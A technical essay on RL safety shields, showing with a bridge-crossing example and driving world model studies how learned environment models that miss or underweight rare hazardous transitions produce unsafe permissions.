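# Unsafe permissions from rare transitions missing in learned environment models

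## Shields, learned models and the error in question

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Nothing in this procedure keeps the agent from harmful actions, either during learning or afterwards. A shield is a second program that, in each state, allows the actions whose risk is within a set limit and blocks the rest. It calculates the risk from a model of the environment, which records what can follow each action and with what probability. Engineers often have to estimate this model from data, and the estimate may omit a rare accident or give it too low a probability. The shield may then give an unsafe permission, meaning that it allows an action whose true risk exceeds the limit.

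### States, actions and transitions

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution gives the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

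A state-action pair is one action taken in one state, and a transition is a state-action pair together with one state that can follow it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells, some of them occupied by buildings. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches cell 4B with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind pushes it into the building at 5B. Flying north from 4A is therefore one state-action pair with two transitions, one of which is a crash.

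A model's transition graph records which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) write it as $T_U(s,a)=\{s' : T(s,a,s')>0\}$, the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. The distinction matters because some shields use only the graph, and a model can have the right graph but the wrong probabilities.

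### What a shield computes

A shield takes two inputs, a safety specification and a model. The specification separates permitted from forbidden behaviour and is independent of the agent's reward. It may include rules about time, such as "the valve stays open for at least three seconds", but a standard construction turns such rules into extra states, so one can treat the specification as a set of unsafe states that the agent must not enter.

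From these inputs the shield computes the lowest risk that the agent can still achieve after each action. Let $x_h(s)$ be the smallest probability, over all ways of acting, of entering an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. The number $h$ is the horizon. For an unsafe state $x_h(s)=1$, and for a safe state with no steps left $x_0(s)=0$. Otherwise

$$x_h(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s').$$

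The sum inside the minimum is the risk of action $a$. It assumes that the agent acts as safely as it can from the next step on. With a risk limit $\varepsilon$, the shield's output for state $s$ is the set of allowed actions

$$\Big\{a : \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,x_{h-1}(s')\le\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

For the drone in cell 4A with one step to go, flying north has risk $1-p$. If this risk is 0.05 and the limit is 0.03, the shield blocks the action. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps in the horizon. Some shields give the agent a list of allowed actions, and others let the agent choose and then overwrite a bad choice. If no action meets the limit, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback, such as braking, landing or taking the safest available action.

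### Shields that forbid all risk, and shields with a limit

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, brought to reinforcement learning in 2018 a shield that allows no risk. The shield treats the environment as an opponent in a game, free to pick any outcome in the model, however improbable. It allows an action only if the agent can avoid unsafe states forever afterwards, whatever the opponent does.

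Their water tank example shows why a shield has to plan ahead. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and a valve once opened has to stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres.

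The drawback is that such a shield blocks every action with any chance, however tiny, of leading to harm later. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out, that may be most actions. Probabilistic shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced, accept a small risk instead. Their original version compared each action with the safest one available in the same state; the fixed limit $\varepsilon$ above is a common later form. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the wind displaced a drone with probability 5%, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a limit of zero the drone learned to fly all the way round the buildings, and with limits of 0.03 or 0.05 it learned a shorter route between them. (A finite horizon is more or less necessary here.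 Given unlimited time, an event with some fixed small chance per step will happen sooner or later, and the shield would be back to blocking almost everything.)

The limit usually applies to each decision, not to a whole run. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk each time and the limit is also 10%. The shield allows the action at every step, because the agent could always behave perfectly afterwards. But an agent that takes it four times in a row comes to harm with probability $1-0.9^4$, about 34%. This is a known weakness of the per-decision rule and can happen even with a flawless model. It is a different problem from an unsafe permission, where even the single decision is riskier than the limit.

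### The condition behind the guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that a shield is correct requires the model to be conservative, meaning that every course of events the real environment can produce must also be possible in the model. Extra possibilities in the model only restrict the agent more than necessary. The proof shows that the agent can violate the specification only after the environment has done something that the model rules out. The shield makes no provision for that event, because its construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the shield. In the water tank, suppose that the valve occasionally let in 3 litres per second. The shield would still allow the agent to open it at 92 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 101.

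Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that a shield cannot prevent harm that arises from a safety-relevant aspect the model fails to capture. A probabilistic shield also needs the model's transition probabilities to be correct, because wrong probabilities give the wrong risk even when the model has the right transitions.

### Why the model comes from data, and why it is finite

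Early work on shields mostly assumed that the model is given. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics a requirement "seldom met in practice". For the drone, this would mean knowing the wind's distribution in every cell. People use reinforcement learning largely because they don't have such a description of the environment.

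So they estimate it. Even the first probabilistic shield contained a learned part. Jansen and colleagues observed how the other moving agents behaved in small practice arenas, counted how often each one took each path given the rough position of the player, and divided by the totals. In general, if the data contain $N(s,a)$ uses of a state-action pair, of which $N(s,a,s')$ ended in $s'$, the simplest estimate of the transition's probability is the observed frequency

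$$\hat T(s,a,s')=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

This is a point estimate, a single number with no margin of error. The formula is the same for ten observations as for ten million.

Robots that see through cameras need a more complex learned model, because nobody can list all their possible states. A neural network, usually called a world model, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. A second network learns from these predictions to estimate how close each situation is to failure. Roboticists call the resulting program a safety filter, but it does the same job as a shield and likewise depends on the accuracy of its model. Cao and Bansal (2026) describe in *When World Models Lie* how an optimistic world model predicts benign outcomes for unsafe actions, which makes the safety estimate overconfident and causes the filter to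 intervene too late.

The shield usually runs on an abstraction of the learned model, a finite model that merges many concrete states into one. This is because the risk calculation visits every state, so the number of states must be finite and manageable. Current shields can handle billions of states, but a water level or a robot's position can take infinitely many values, and combinations of features multiply quickly. Alshiekh and colleagues divided the water level into one-litre bands. Jansen and colleagues dropped everything irrelevant to safety, such as which rewards the agent had already collected, which made their models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. At run time the shield receives only the merged state. Errors can therefore enter through the data, the model fitting or the merging, and the shield has no independent way to detect them.

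### A bridge and a detour

The rest of the argument uses the example of a robot that has to get to the other side of a river. It can cross a narrow bridge, where the true chance of a fall is 0.01 per crossing, or take a longer, safe detour. The shield allows the bridge if the estimated chance of a fall per crossing is below 0.005. The MDP for this example has three states (near bank, far bank, fallen) and two actions on the near bank. Crossing the bridge has two possible transitions, and taking the detour has one.

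A shield with the true model would block the bridge, because its risk is twice the limit. Suppose instead the model is learned from a log of 100 independent crossings, none of which ended in a fall. The observed frequency of a fall is zero, so in the learned model the crossing leads to the far bank with probability 1. The bridge then has zero risk in the model, and the shield allows it.

The arithmetic is correct. The log is not unusual either, because the probability of 100 crossings without a fall is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If many teams each collected 100 crossings of this bridge and built a shield in this way, more than a third of them would end up with the unsafe permission. The others would have recorded at least one fall, so they would estimate the probability of a fall to be at least 0.01, and their shields would block the bridge.

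### Three gaps in the data

People often use "insufficient data" to describe three different situations. These differ in what the log contains, and therefore in what could reveal the problem.

**The action was never tried.** Suppose the robot has only taken the detour. Then $N(s,a)=0$ for the bridge, the observed frequency is 0/0, and the shield's behavior depends on a default that a programmer chose. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual convention for point estimates, which sets every transition of an untried state-action pair to zero. With those zeros, the risk formula above makes the bridge look perfectly safe. The zero count at least makes this gap visible. One existing method that Galesloot and colleagues build on keeps the old policy wherever a state-action pair occurs no more often than a chosen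 threshold.

The same idea applies to neural world models, although they have no counts to look up. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a world model for a simulated car on data that never includes driving into one of two forbidden regions. When the model had to predict such a drive, it predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe spot. Their remedy is to train several predictors and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

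**The action was tried, and its bad outcome never occurred.** An example is the bridge after the robot has crossed it 100 times without falling. The fall is a missing transition, meaning that it is possible in the environment but has probability zero in the learned model. A visit threshold of 50 would permit the crossing because the robot has already made it 100 times. Measuring disagreement among predictors may not help much either, since networks trained on the same 100 safe crossings will probably all predict that the robot reaches the far bank. Cao and Bansal found a similar problem when a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times faster than in training. The predictors' disagreement stayed low although their predictions were wrong. Unlike in the bridge example, the car's environment had changed since training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that, without further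 assumptions, a standard confidence interval cannot prove a transition absent, however many observations have failed to show it.

**The bad outcome occurred, but too rarely.** Suppose the log records one fall in 300 crossings, when the true rate implies an average of three. The estimate is 1/300, about 0.0033, which is below the limit, so the shield allows the bridge even though the log contains a fall. Exactly one fall in 300 crossings has a probability of about 15%, so this case is not unusual either. The fall is an underweighted transition, meaning that the learned model includes it with a probability well below the true one.

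The error in question is a missing or underweighted transition, and the two are not always distinct. Both Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues assume that the transition graph is known in advance, so an engineer would know that a crossing can end in a fall even if none has. The graph does not give the probability of that fall, however. At its lowest setting, the simplest estimator in Brorholt and colleagues reduces to the observed frequency, so it assigns probability zero to a transition that is in the graph but not in the data. A shield that forbids all risk blocks the bridge permanently after one recorded fall, so underweighting cannot cause it to permit an unsafe crossing, while a probabilistic shield is vulnerable to both errors.

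## How a missing transition turns into a permission

The shield receives the log of 100 crossings only as a table of transition probabilities. A short calculation on that table determines everything the shield permits.

### The calculation on the bridge

The risk recursion from the previous section is easier to follow here in terms of safety. Let $y_h(s)=1-x_h(s)$ be the highest probability of staying out of unsafe states for $h$ steps from state $s$. For any safe state with steps left, the recursion becomes

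$$y_h(s)=\max_a y_h(s,a),\qquad y_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,y_{h-1}(s').$$

The calculation starts at $h=0$ and works upwards, so each round needs only the numbers from the round before.

On the far bank the trip is over and the robot is safe, so $y_h=1$ there for every $h$. For the fallen state $y_h=0$. With the true probabilities, the ratings of the two actions on the near bank are

$$y_h(\text{near},\text{bridge})=0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0=0.99,\qquad y_h(\text{near},\text{detour})=1.$$

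In the model learned from 100 safe crossings, the term for the fall has probability zero and the bridge's rating becomes $1\times 1=1$.

The shield then applies its permission rule, which in its absolute form is usually to allow an action if $y_h(s,a)\ge 1-\varepsilon$. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, use a default limit of 0.05 over 100 steps. The shield for the bridge requires the risk to be strictly below 0.005, so the rating has to be above 0.995. The true rating of 0.99 is too low, but the learned rating of 1 passes. Even lowering the limit to one in a million would not block the bridge, though it would block a great many other actions.

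Jansen and colleagues chose the relative form, which compares each action with the safest alternative, because in some states every action carries a large risk and a fixed limit would block them all. Their shield allows an action if $\delta$ times its risk is no greater than the lowest risk of any action in that state, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and higher values are stricter. With the true model, the detour has zero risk, so the shield blocks the bridge for every positive $\delta$. With the learned model, both actions have zero risk, so the shield allows the bridge even at $\delta=1$, where it allows only the safest actions.

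Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, compare probabilities of safety instead. They block an action if its probability of staying safe over the next two steps is below $\lambda$ times that of the safest action, with $\lambda=0.95$. That setting would allow the bridge even with a perfect model, since 0.99 is above 0.95. With $\lambda=0.996$, the rule would block the bridge in the true model and allow it in the learned one.

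Under a relative rule, the missing fall can also block the safer action, which is worse than adding an extra permission. Suppose the detour has a risk of 0.001 and the model has it right. The lowest risk on the near bank should then be 0.001, but the learned model wrongly gives the bridge a risk of zero. Jansen and colleagues' rule therefore blocks the detour, because no positive multiple of 0.001 is at most zero. The robot can then take only the bridge, which is ten times as dangerous.

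During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an action with no data leaves the agent where it is, so that the shield does not prevent exploration. In the recursion, this gives the action a rating of 1 in any safe state, because the agent could repeat it forever. For the final shield, they recommend assuming instead that every untried action leads to an unsafe state, which blocks it. This precaution is sensible, but it applies only to state-action pairs that are absent from the model. Crossing the bridge is in the model because it was recorded 100 times, so it keeps its rating of 1.

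### A wrong graph and a wrong probability

If a transition's true probability is 0.01, the horizon determines how much worse it is to learn a probability of 0 than a probability of 0.001.

Suppose the detour is closed and the robot's job is to cross the bridge again and again. The model now has a single working state with a single action. With probability $p$ the crossing ends in a fall, and with probability $1-p$ the robot is back in the working state. The recursion becomes $y_h=(1-p)\,y_{h-1}$ with $y_0=1$, so $y_h=(1-p)^h$ and the risk over $h$ crossings is

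$$x_h=1-(1-p)^h.$$

As $h$ grows without limit, $(1-p)^h$ shrinks to zero for every positive $p$. The eventual risk is therefore 1 whether $p$ is 0.01 or one in a billion, but it is 0 when $p=0$. If the true $p$ is 0.01, a learned value of 0.001 still gives the correct eventual risk, while a learned value of zero gives a risk of 0 instead of 1.

*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) uses the same kind of loop to show that long-run results can jump when the transition graph changes. It also proves that they cannot jump when the graph stays the same. If two models with $n$ states have the same graph, and each probability in one is within a factor of $1+r$ of its counterpart in the other, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state differs between them by at most $(1+r)^{2n}-1$. This bound goes to zero as $r$ does. A missing transition makes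 the ratio infinite, so the bound gives no information.

The bound is less useful for rare transitions, because they tend to have the largest relative errors. For the two-state loop, the bound is about 0.04 if the probabilities agree to within 1%. If they agree only to within a factor of two, the bound is 15, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Getting the graph right therefore guarantees little unless the relative errors are already small.

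Chatterjee argues that assuming a known graph is often realistic, because a designer usually knows which variables a step can change and has to estimate only the probabilities. This seems right for a system built from familiar parts, but less convincing for a hazard nobody has thought of, since the graph would not include it.

Over a finite horizon, the risk doesn't jump at $p=0$, because $1-(1-p)^h$ is continuous there and is close to $hp$ when $hp$ is small. If an engineer added the fall to the learned model with a token probability of $10^{-8}$, the model's graph would be correct and the eventual risk would be 1. But the risk over 200 crossings would be 0.000002, so a shield with a limit of 0.005 would still allow the bridge. The danger with such a shield depends on how much the model underestimates the probability of a fall, whether or not the learned value is exactly zero.

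Over 200 crossings the true risk is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, and the learned model puts it at zero. This figure does not depend on the detour being closed. With the detour open, a shield with the true model rates a single crossing at 0.01, since the robot could take the detour ever after, and blocks it. With the learned model the shield renews its permission on every trip, and a robot that prefers the shorter route will make all 200 crossings. In a test environment that Brorholt and colleagues call crossroads, one of two roads pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state at each of 100 steps. Agents without a shield learned to take it, and about 40% of their runs ended in harm. (A shield that looks too few steps ahead can permit such a road as well, for reasons unrelated to missing data.)

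Keeping account of past risk does not solve the problem. Heck and colleagues describe a shield that adds up the risk the agent has taken and restricts it to the safest actions once the total passes a threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent a budget of violation probability to spend over the whole run. Both ideas address the build-up of small known risks. If the model puts the risk of a crossing at zero, each crossing adds nothing to the total and takes nothing from the budget, so neither mechanism ever stops the robot. (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate their budget from ranges of probabilities, which avoids this particular zero.)

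### How far off the risk can be

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much damage an error in the model can do. It needs a measure of one-step error. For a state-action pair, take half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and learned probabilities. This is the amount of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong outcomes. For the bridge it is $\tfrac12(|0.99-1|+|0.01-0|)=0.01$. Let $d$ be the largest such error over all state-action pairs, and let $e_h$ be the largest error in the $h$-step risk of any state. For any one action, the error in its risk splits into two parts:

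$$\Big|\sum_{s'}T\,x_{h-1}-\sum_{s'}\hat T\,\hat x_{h-1}\Big|\;\le\;\Big|\sum_{s'}(T-\hat T)\,x_{h-1}\Big|+\sum_{s'}\hat T\,\big|x_{h-1}-\hat x_{h-1}\big|\;\le\; d+e_{h-1}.$$

The first part comes from the wrong probabilities in this step and is at most $d$, because a risk lies between 0 and 1. The second is the error carried over from later steps. Picking the safest action in each model cannot widen the largest gap, so $e_h\le d+e_{h-1}$. With no steps left there is no error, and therefore

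$$e_h\le h\,d.$$

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, for total reward instead of risk. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof overcounts, because it lets the same probability go astray at step after step. They follow the overlap between the two models' predictions instead. At each step at least a fraction $1-d$ of the overlap survives, so after $h$ steps at least $(1-d)^h$ of it remains. Applied to risk, their argument gives

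$$e_h\le 1-(1-d)^h.$$

They also prove that nobody can improve their bound without further assumptions, by constructing a pair of models that reaches it. In one model the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, and in the other it leaves that state with a small fixed probability at each step. This is the loop from the previous subsection, and the two models differ by a missing transition. The robot's repeated bridge crossing is therefore the lemma's worst case.

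| Crossings | True risk | Risk in the model without the fall | Simple bound on the error, $hd$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 87% | 0 | 200% |

If the learned risk plus $hd$ is within the limit, the lemma guarantees that the permission is correct, whatever the details of the error, but this condition is strict. With Brorholt and colleagues' default limit of 0.05 over 100 steps and a learned risk of zero, $d$ must be at most 0.0005, so the model may misplace at most one part in 2,000 of the probability for any state-action pair. Jansen and colleagues suggest a collision limit of 0.5% for an autonomous taxi, which would lower this to one part in 20,000 over 100 steps.

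*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a less strict version, which averages the one-step error over the states and actions that the agent visits in the learned model. A bad estimate then adds nothing to the average if the agent never goes there. But a false estimate of zero risk makes the agent more likely to go there, at least when the route is also quicker.

Once $hd$ reaches 1, the simple bound is uninformative, since no risk can be wrong by more than 1. For the bridge this happens at 100 crossings. A more basic difficulty is that $d$ compares the learned model with the true one, which the engineer does not have. A log of 100 safe crossings is compatible with both $d=0$ and $d=0.01$. The lemma converts a bound on the one-step error into a bound on the risk, but the bound on the one-step error has to come from data or from knowledge of the bridge. *Theoretical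 Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Lobel and Parr's result, that improvement will have to come from how people train models because the analysis of the gap cannot be tightened further.

### How the error spreads backwards

So far the wrong permission has been only for the bridge. But an error at the river also changes the ratings of earlier states, because the recursion computes each state's rating from the ratings of the states that can follow it.

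In a variant of this example, the detour turns off at a fork a kilometre before the river. Beyond the fork the track is too narrow to turn round, and the bridge is the only way forward. With the true model, the track has a rating of 0.99. The action that leads onto it from the fork has the same rating, so the shield blocks that action. With the learned model, both ratings are 1, and the shield allows it. If an engineer corrects the model once the robot is on the track, it is too late, because no action meets the limit any more. The usual fallback is the safest available action, which is to cross the bridge.

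The error in an earlier state's risk depends on what fraction of runs from that state lead to the bridge, not on how many steps away the bridge is, provided the horizon is long enough to include the crossing. If that fraction is $q$, the error is $0.01q$, which is the full 0.01 when every run gets there. The errors from several bad bridges on one route roughly add up.

The recursion assumes safe behaviour later on, so it also certifies an action because of an escape route that the agent may never use. Suppose the robot can stop to do a job on the near bank, and there is a probability of 0.8 that a flood cuts off the detour while it works and forces it to leave over the bridge. The true risk of the job is $0.8\times 0.01=0.008$, which is above the limit of 0.005. In the learned model, crossing the bridge carries no risk, so the job carries none either, and the shield allows it.

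The permission is unsafe even if the log contains thousands of observations of this job and the model has the probability of a flood exactly right, because the error is in a different state-action pair, which the robot may not have used for months. An engineer who checks the model only around the robot's usual actions will not find the error.

Having more options makes the problem worse. Suppose there are ten bridges, each with a true fall probability of 0.01 and its own independent log of 100 crossings. Each log has a 37% chance of containing no falls, so the chance that at least one of the ten contains none is $1-0.634^{10}$, about 99%. The maximum in the recursion selects such a bridge and passes its rating of 1 back to the near bank. The near bank is therefore almost certain to be rated perfectly safe, although no bridge is safer than any other. In general, taking the best of many noisy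 estimates tends to select ones that are too optimistic.

### When the fall is in the model but too rare

A longer log makes it less likely that the fall is missing altogether. With 400 crossings the true rate implies an average of four falls, and the shield allows the bridge only if the estimate is below 0.005, which means at most one recorded fall. The probability of this is

$$0.99^{400}+400\times 0.01\times 0.99^{399}\approx 0.018+0.073=0.091.$$

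So about 9% of such logs lead to an unsafe permission, with an estimate of 0.0025 at most. (If the shield also allowed an estimate of exactly 0.005, two falls would be acceptable and the figure would rise to 24%. Whether the rule uses "below" or "at most" is easy to overlook in code.)

Only a fifth of these unsafe permissions come from logs without a fall. In the rest, the model includes the fall but assigns it a quarter of its true probability. As the data grow, the share from logs that contain a fall increases. With 1,000 crossings, the chance of recording no falls is one in 23,000, but the chance of recording fewer than five, and so of permitting the bridge, is still about 3%. Someone who checks only that every known hazard appears in the model would miss nearly all of these cases.

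Underweighting a fall does less harm than omitting it in one respect, because the learned risk still grows with the number of crossings. At 0.0025 per crossing, a route over two such bridges has a learned risk just under 0.005 and passes. A route over three has a learned risk of about 0.0075, and the shield blocks it. Over 200 crossings, the learned risk would be 39%, far below the true 87% but well above any reasonable limit. A shield that looks further ahead can therefore catch some underweighted hazards, but it can't catch a missing fall, because the learned risk is zero at every horizon.

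The error can be worse than in the single-bridge case when harm requires several rare events. If it requires two in a row, and the model assigns each a quarter of its true probability, the learned risk is a sixteenth of the true risk. These factors multiply along the path, so modest errors at several steps can hide the risk of a serious accident.

### Shields that forbid all risk

A shield that tolerates no risk depends only on whether harm is possible, not on the size of any probability. Harm has a positive probability exactly when some chain of possible transitions leads to an unsafe state, because a product of positive numbers is positive. If the model puts the chance of a fall at one in a billion when it is really one in a hundred, the model still contains the chain, so the shield still blocks the bridge.

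Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, state the general result for models whose transition probabilities are variables. If two models have the same graph, then for any fixed way of acting, the probability of reaching a given set of states is 0 in both models or in neither, and the same holds for a probability of 1.

A missing transition can break the only chain that leads to harm, leaving no path to harm in the model for the shield to detect. Junges and colleagues also show that removing transitions never makes an unreachable set of states reachable. For a shield that forbids all risk, an omission can therefore add permissions but never remove them. When the risk limit is above zero, the error can go in either direction. If the log had missed a rare rescue instead of a rare fall, the action would look more dangerous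 than it is.

When the log has 100 crossings of the bridge, both kinds of shield have a 37% chance of giving an unsafe permission, since one recorded fall is enough to make either of them block the bridge. At 400 crossings, the chance is 1.8% for the shield that forbids all risk and 9% for the one with a limit of 0.005. However, the shield that forbids all risk blocks the bridge permanently after a single fall in ten million crossings, or a single sensor fault that the log records as a fall.

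## Why hazardous transitions are scarce in the training data

The 37% chance of a log without falls applies when someone sends the robot over the bridge 100 times and records every result. Most real logs come from people who were trying to get a job done without accidents, so these logs contain fewer falls than chance alone would produce.

The number of times a hazard should appear in a log is the product of three factors:

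$$E=N(s)\;\pi_b(a\mid s)\;p.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $p$ is the probability that the action ends in harm. The middle factor $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is the fraction of visits on which the robot took the action. This fraction depends on the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the robot followed during logging.

Suppose the robot has logged a million steps. It stood on the near bank in 1% of them, which makes 10,000 visits, and its operators sent it over the bridge on 0.5% of those visits. That gives 50 crossings, and the expected number of falls is

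$$10{,}000\times 0.005\times 0.01=0.5.$$

The log has about a 60% chance of containing no falls. With the same habits, the operators would need six million steps to expect three falls. The total size of a log is therefore a poor measure of how well it covers the bridge.

They could record falls faster by having the robot cross on every second visit, which would raise the expected number, $E$, to 50. But $E$ is also the expected number of accidents during data collection, so a real robot would have to fall about 50 times to produce those records.

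### Careful operators

Careful people reduce the first factor by staying away from the river and the second by taking the detour when they get there. They also step in when something starts to go wrong. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so when a driving log contains a dangerous situation, it almost always ends safely. The dangerous state may be well covered, but the logged action there is nearly always braking, so the data lacks examples of what happens when a driver carries on.

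Operators can distort the third factor too. Suppose a crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.001 in calm weather and 0.019 in strong wind, and the wind is strong half the time, so the average is 0.01. Sensible operators cross only when it is calm. If the model's states do not include the wind, the observed frequency settles at 0.001, and the shield allows crossing in any weather. More data of the same kind will not help, because the log measures the risk only in calm weather, while the shield needs the risk across all weather. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states that a prediction learned from logged actions matches the effect of choosing the action only if the logged choice carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history. This condition fails here because a crossing in the log implies calm weather.

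### Accidents that drop out of the log

Some falls happen but never make it into the model's training data. People often collect robot data to teach robots by example, and a failed attempt is a bad example. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, describes failures in such datasets as "sparse, filtered out, or entirely absent".

Partial filtering is enough to cause an unsafe permission. Suppose each crossing is its own episode, and a fraction $r$ of the episodes that end in a fall goes missing. The frequency of falls among the remaining crossings then approaches

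$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

With $p=0.01$ and $r=0.6$, this is about 0.004, which is below the shield's limit of 0.005. So a team that loses 60% of its accident records will end up allowing the bridge no matter how long it collects data.

Hazardous transitions can be lost when data is recorded or prepared for training. If a fall breaks the recorder, the log stops at the bridge with no next state, so a program that counts pairs of consecutive states will skip the fall. Short runs also supply fewer examples when a neural network learns from clips of fixed length. A safe run of 1,000 frames contains 976 overlapping clips of 25 frames. A run that ends in an accident after 30 frames contains six, only one of which includes the last frame, and a run of 20 frames contains none.

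Even researchers who seek out accident data can't use all of it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* started with 8,815 training videos of traffic accidents and kept 6,194, about 70%, after removing those that were of poor quality, had fewer than 25 frames or lacked the necessary labels. The remaining clips had no sensor record of the car's path, so the researchers had to estimate it from the images.

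### Hazards that nobody programmed

Accidents in a simulator do no real harm, so an agent can take dangerous actions as often as anyone likes. This solves the problem with the first two factors. The simulator's developers set the third, $p$. If they did not think to include falls, then $p=0$, and even a billion simulated crossings will contain no falls.

In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) authored hazards by editing recordings of safe driving so that the car left the road, drove into a fixed obstacle or hit another road user. They moved the car along its new path through the scene as originally recorded, so the other road users did not react. This may be enough to teach a model that walls are solid, but it cannot teach the model about black ice, or about a driver behind who brakes too late, because neither is among the three kinds of failure.

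### How a shield stops the data that would correct it

Once a shield blocks action $a$ in state $s$, the agent no longer takes it there, and $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is zero in every later log. The model's estimate for that action therefore stays as it was when the shield blocked it. Brorholt and colleagues, who recompute a shield while the agent is learning, warn that an over-cautious shield can in the extreme prevent all exploration, so the agent never collects the data needed to relax the shield.

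This feedback makes wrong blocks much more persistent than wrong permissions. In the variant where the detour has a true risk of 0.001, there is about a 10% chance that the first 100 uses include an accident. If they do, the estimate is at least 0.01, the shield blocks the detour, and the robot collects no more data that could correct the estimate. A wrongly permitted bridge keeps producing data. After 100 safe crossings, the robot will make another 100 on average before it falls. That accident raises the estimate to about 0.005, and the shield then corrects the error by blocking the bridge.

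Over-caution is not dangerous in itself, but it leaves gaps in the data that can cause an unsafe permission later. Suppose a shield blocks the narrow track from the fork to the bridge, so the robot collects no data beyond the fork. If an engineer later raises the risk limit and the track opens, the shield has to rate the bridge from the few crossings made before the block.

The more common cause is probably retraining on a log recorded while an earlier shield was active. Suppose the first shield measures the wind and blocks the bridge whenever it is strong. After a year, the log contains thousands of crossings, nearly all of them safe because the shield prevented crossings in strong wind. A second team uses this log to build a simpler shield without a wind sensor, estimates the risk of a fall at 0.001 and allows the bridge in all weather.

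Brorholt and colleagues describe one way to keep collecting data. If the model gives a range for each action's risk, the shield can compare the lower end of that range with the limit. With a range of 10% to 30% and a limit of 20%, this optimistic shield allows the action, while a cautious shield, which uses the upper end, blocks it. The optimistic shield gets its data by allowing actions whose risk may well exceed the limit.

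### Driving models trained on safe logs

Driving research gives the best evidence that models trained on safe logs predict harmless outcomes for dangerous actions. World models for driving take camera images or a map of the scene, along with a planned path for the car, and predict what will happen next. The experiments below document failures of prediction, but none included a shield. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one, that a shield computed from such predictions would allow the dangerous path.

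The most direct test is in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*. For each of 100 real crashes recorded on dashcams, each model generated a video from a single frame about half a second before the impact and the path that the car actually took. People who did not know which model had made each video then judged whether it showed a collision. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the collision in 9 and 12 of the 100 cases. A new model, trained on routine driving and crash videos in roughly equal parts, predicted it in 86.

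Half a second is too short for the difficulty of long-range prediction to explain the low scores. In many of the failures, the predicted car left its given path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In some, the other vehicle vanished. The new model did raise more false alarms, predicting a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same collection, compared with 2% for each of the other models.

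The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials, and a scoring rule used the predicted videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the rule chose to brake in every case with the new model and in 30% of cases with Vista. Before it started to cross, the rule always chose correctly with Vista and did so 90% of the time with the new model. The new model's three errors were all braking too early.

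These gaps are large, but crash data may not account for all of them. The new model's training objective also gave extra weight to other road users, and its test crashes came from the same collection as its training crashes. Two other studies that changed the data but kept the same model found smaller effects.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on about four million clips of human driving, with and without 88,000 clips from a simulator. Some of the simulated cars chose their steering and speed at random. On recordings from a dataset the model had never seen, adding the simulated clips reduced the error between the commanded path and the predicted one from 1.18 to 0.86. The model's predictions were then used to choose between two driving programs in 300 scenes where one fails and the other succeeds. The driving score, out of 100, was 74.1 with the simulated clips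 and 69.7 without them. Vista, another system, scored 59.2, so other differences between the systems mattered more here than the simulated data.

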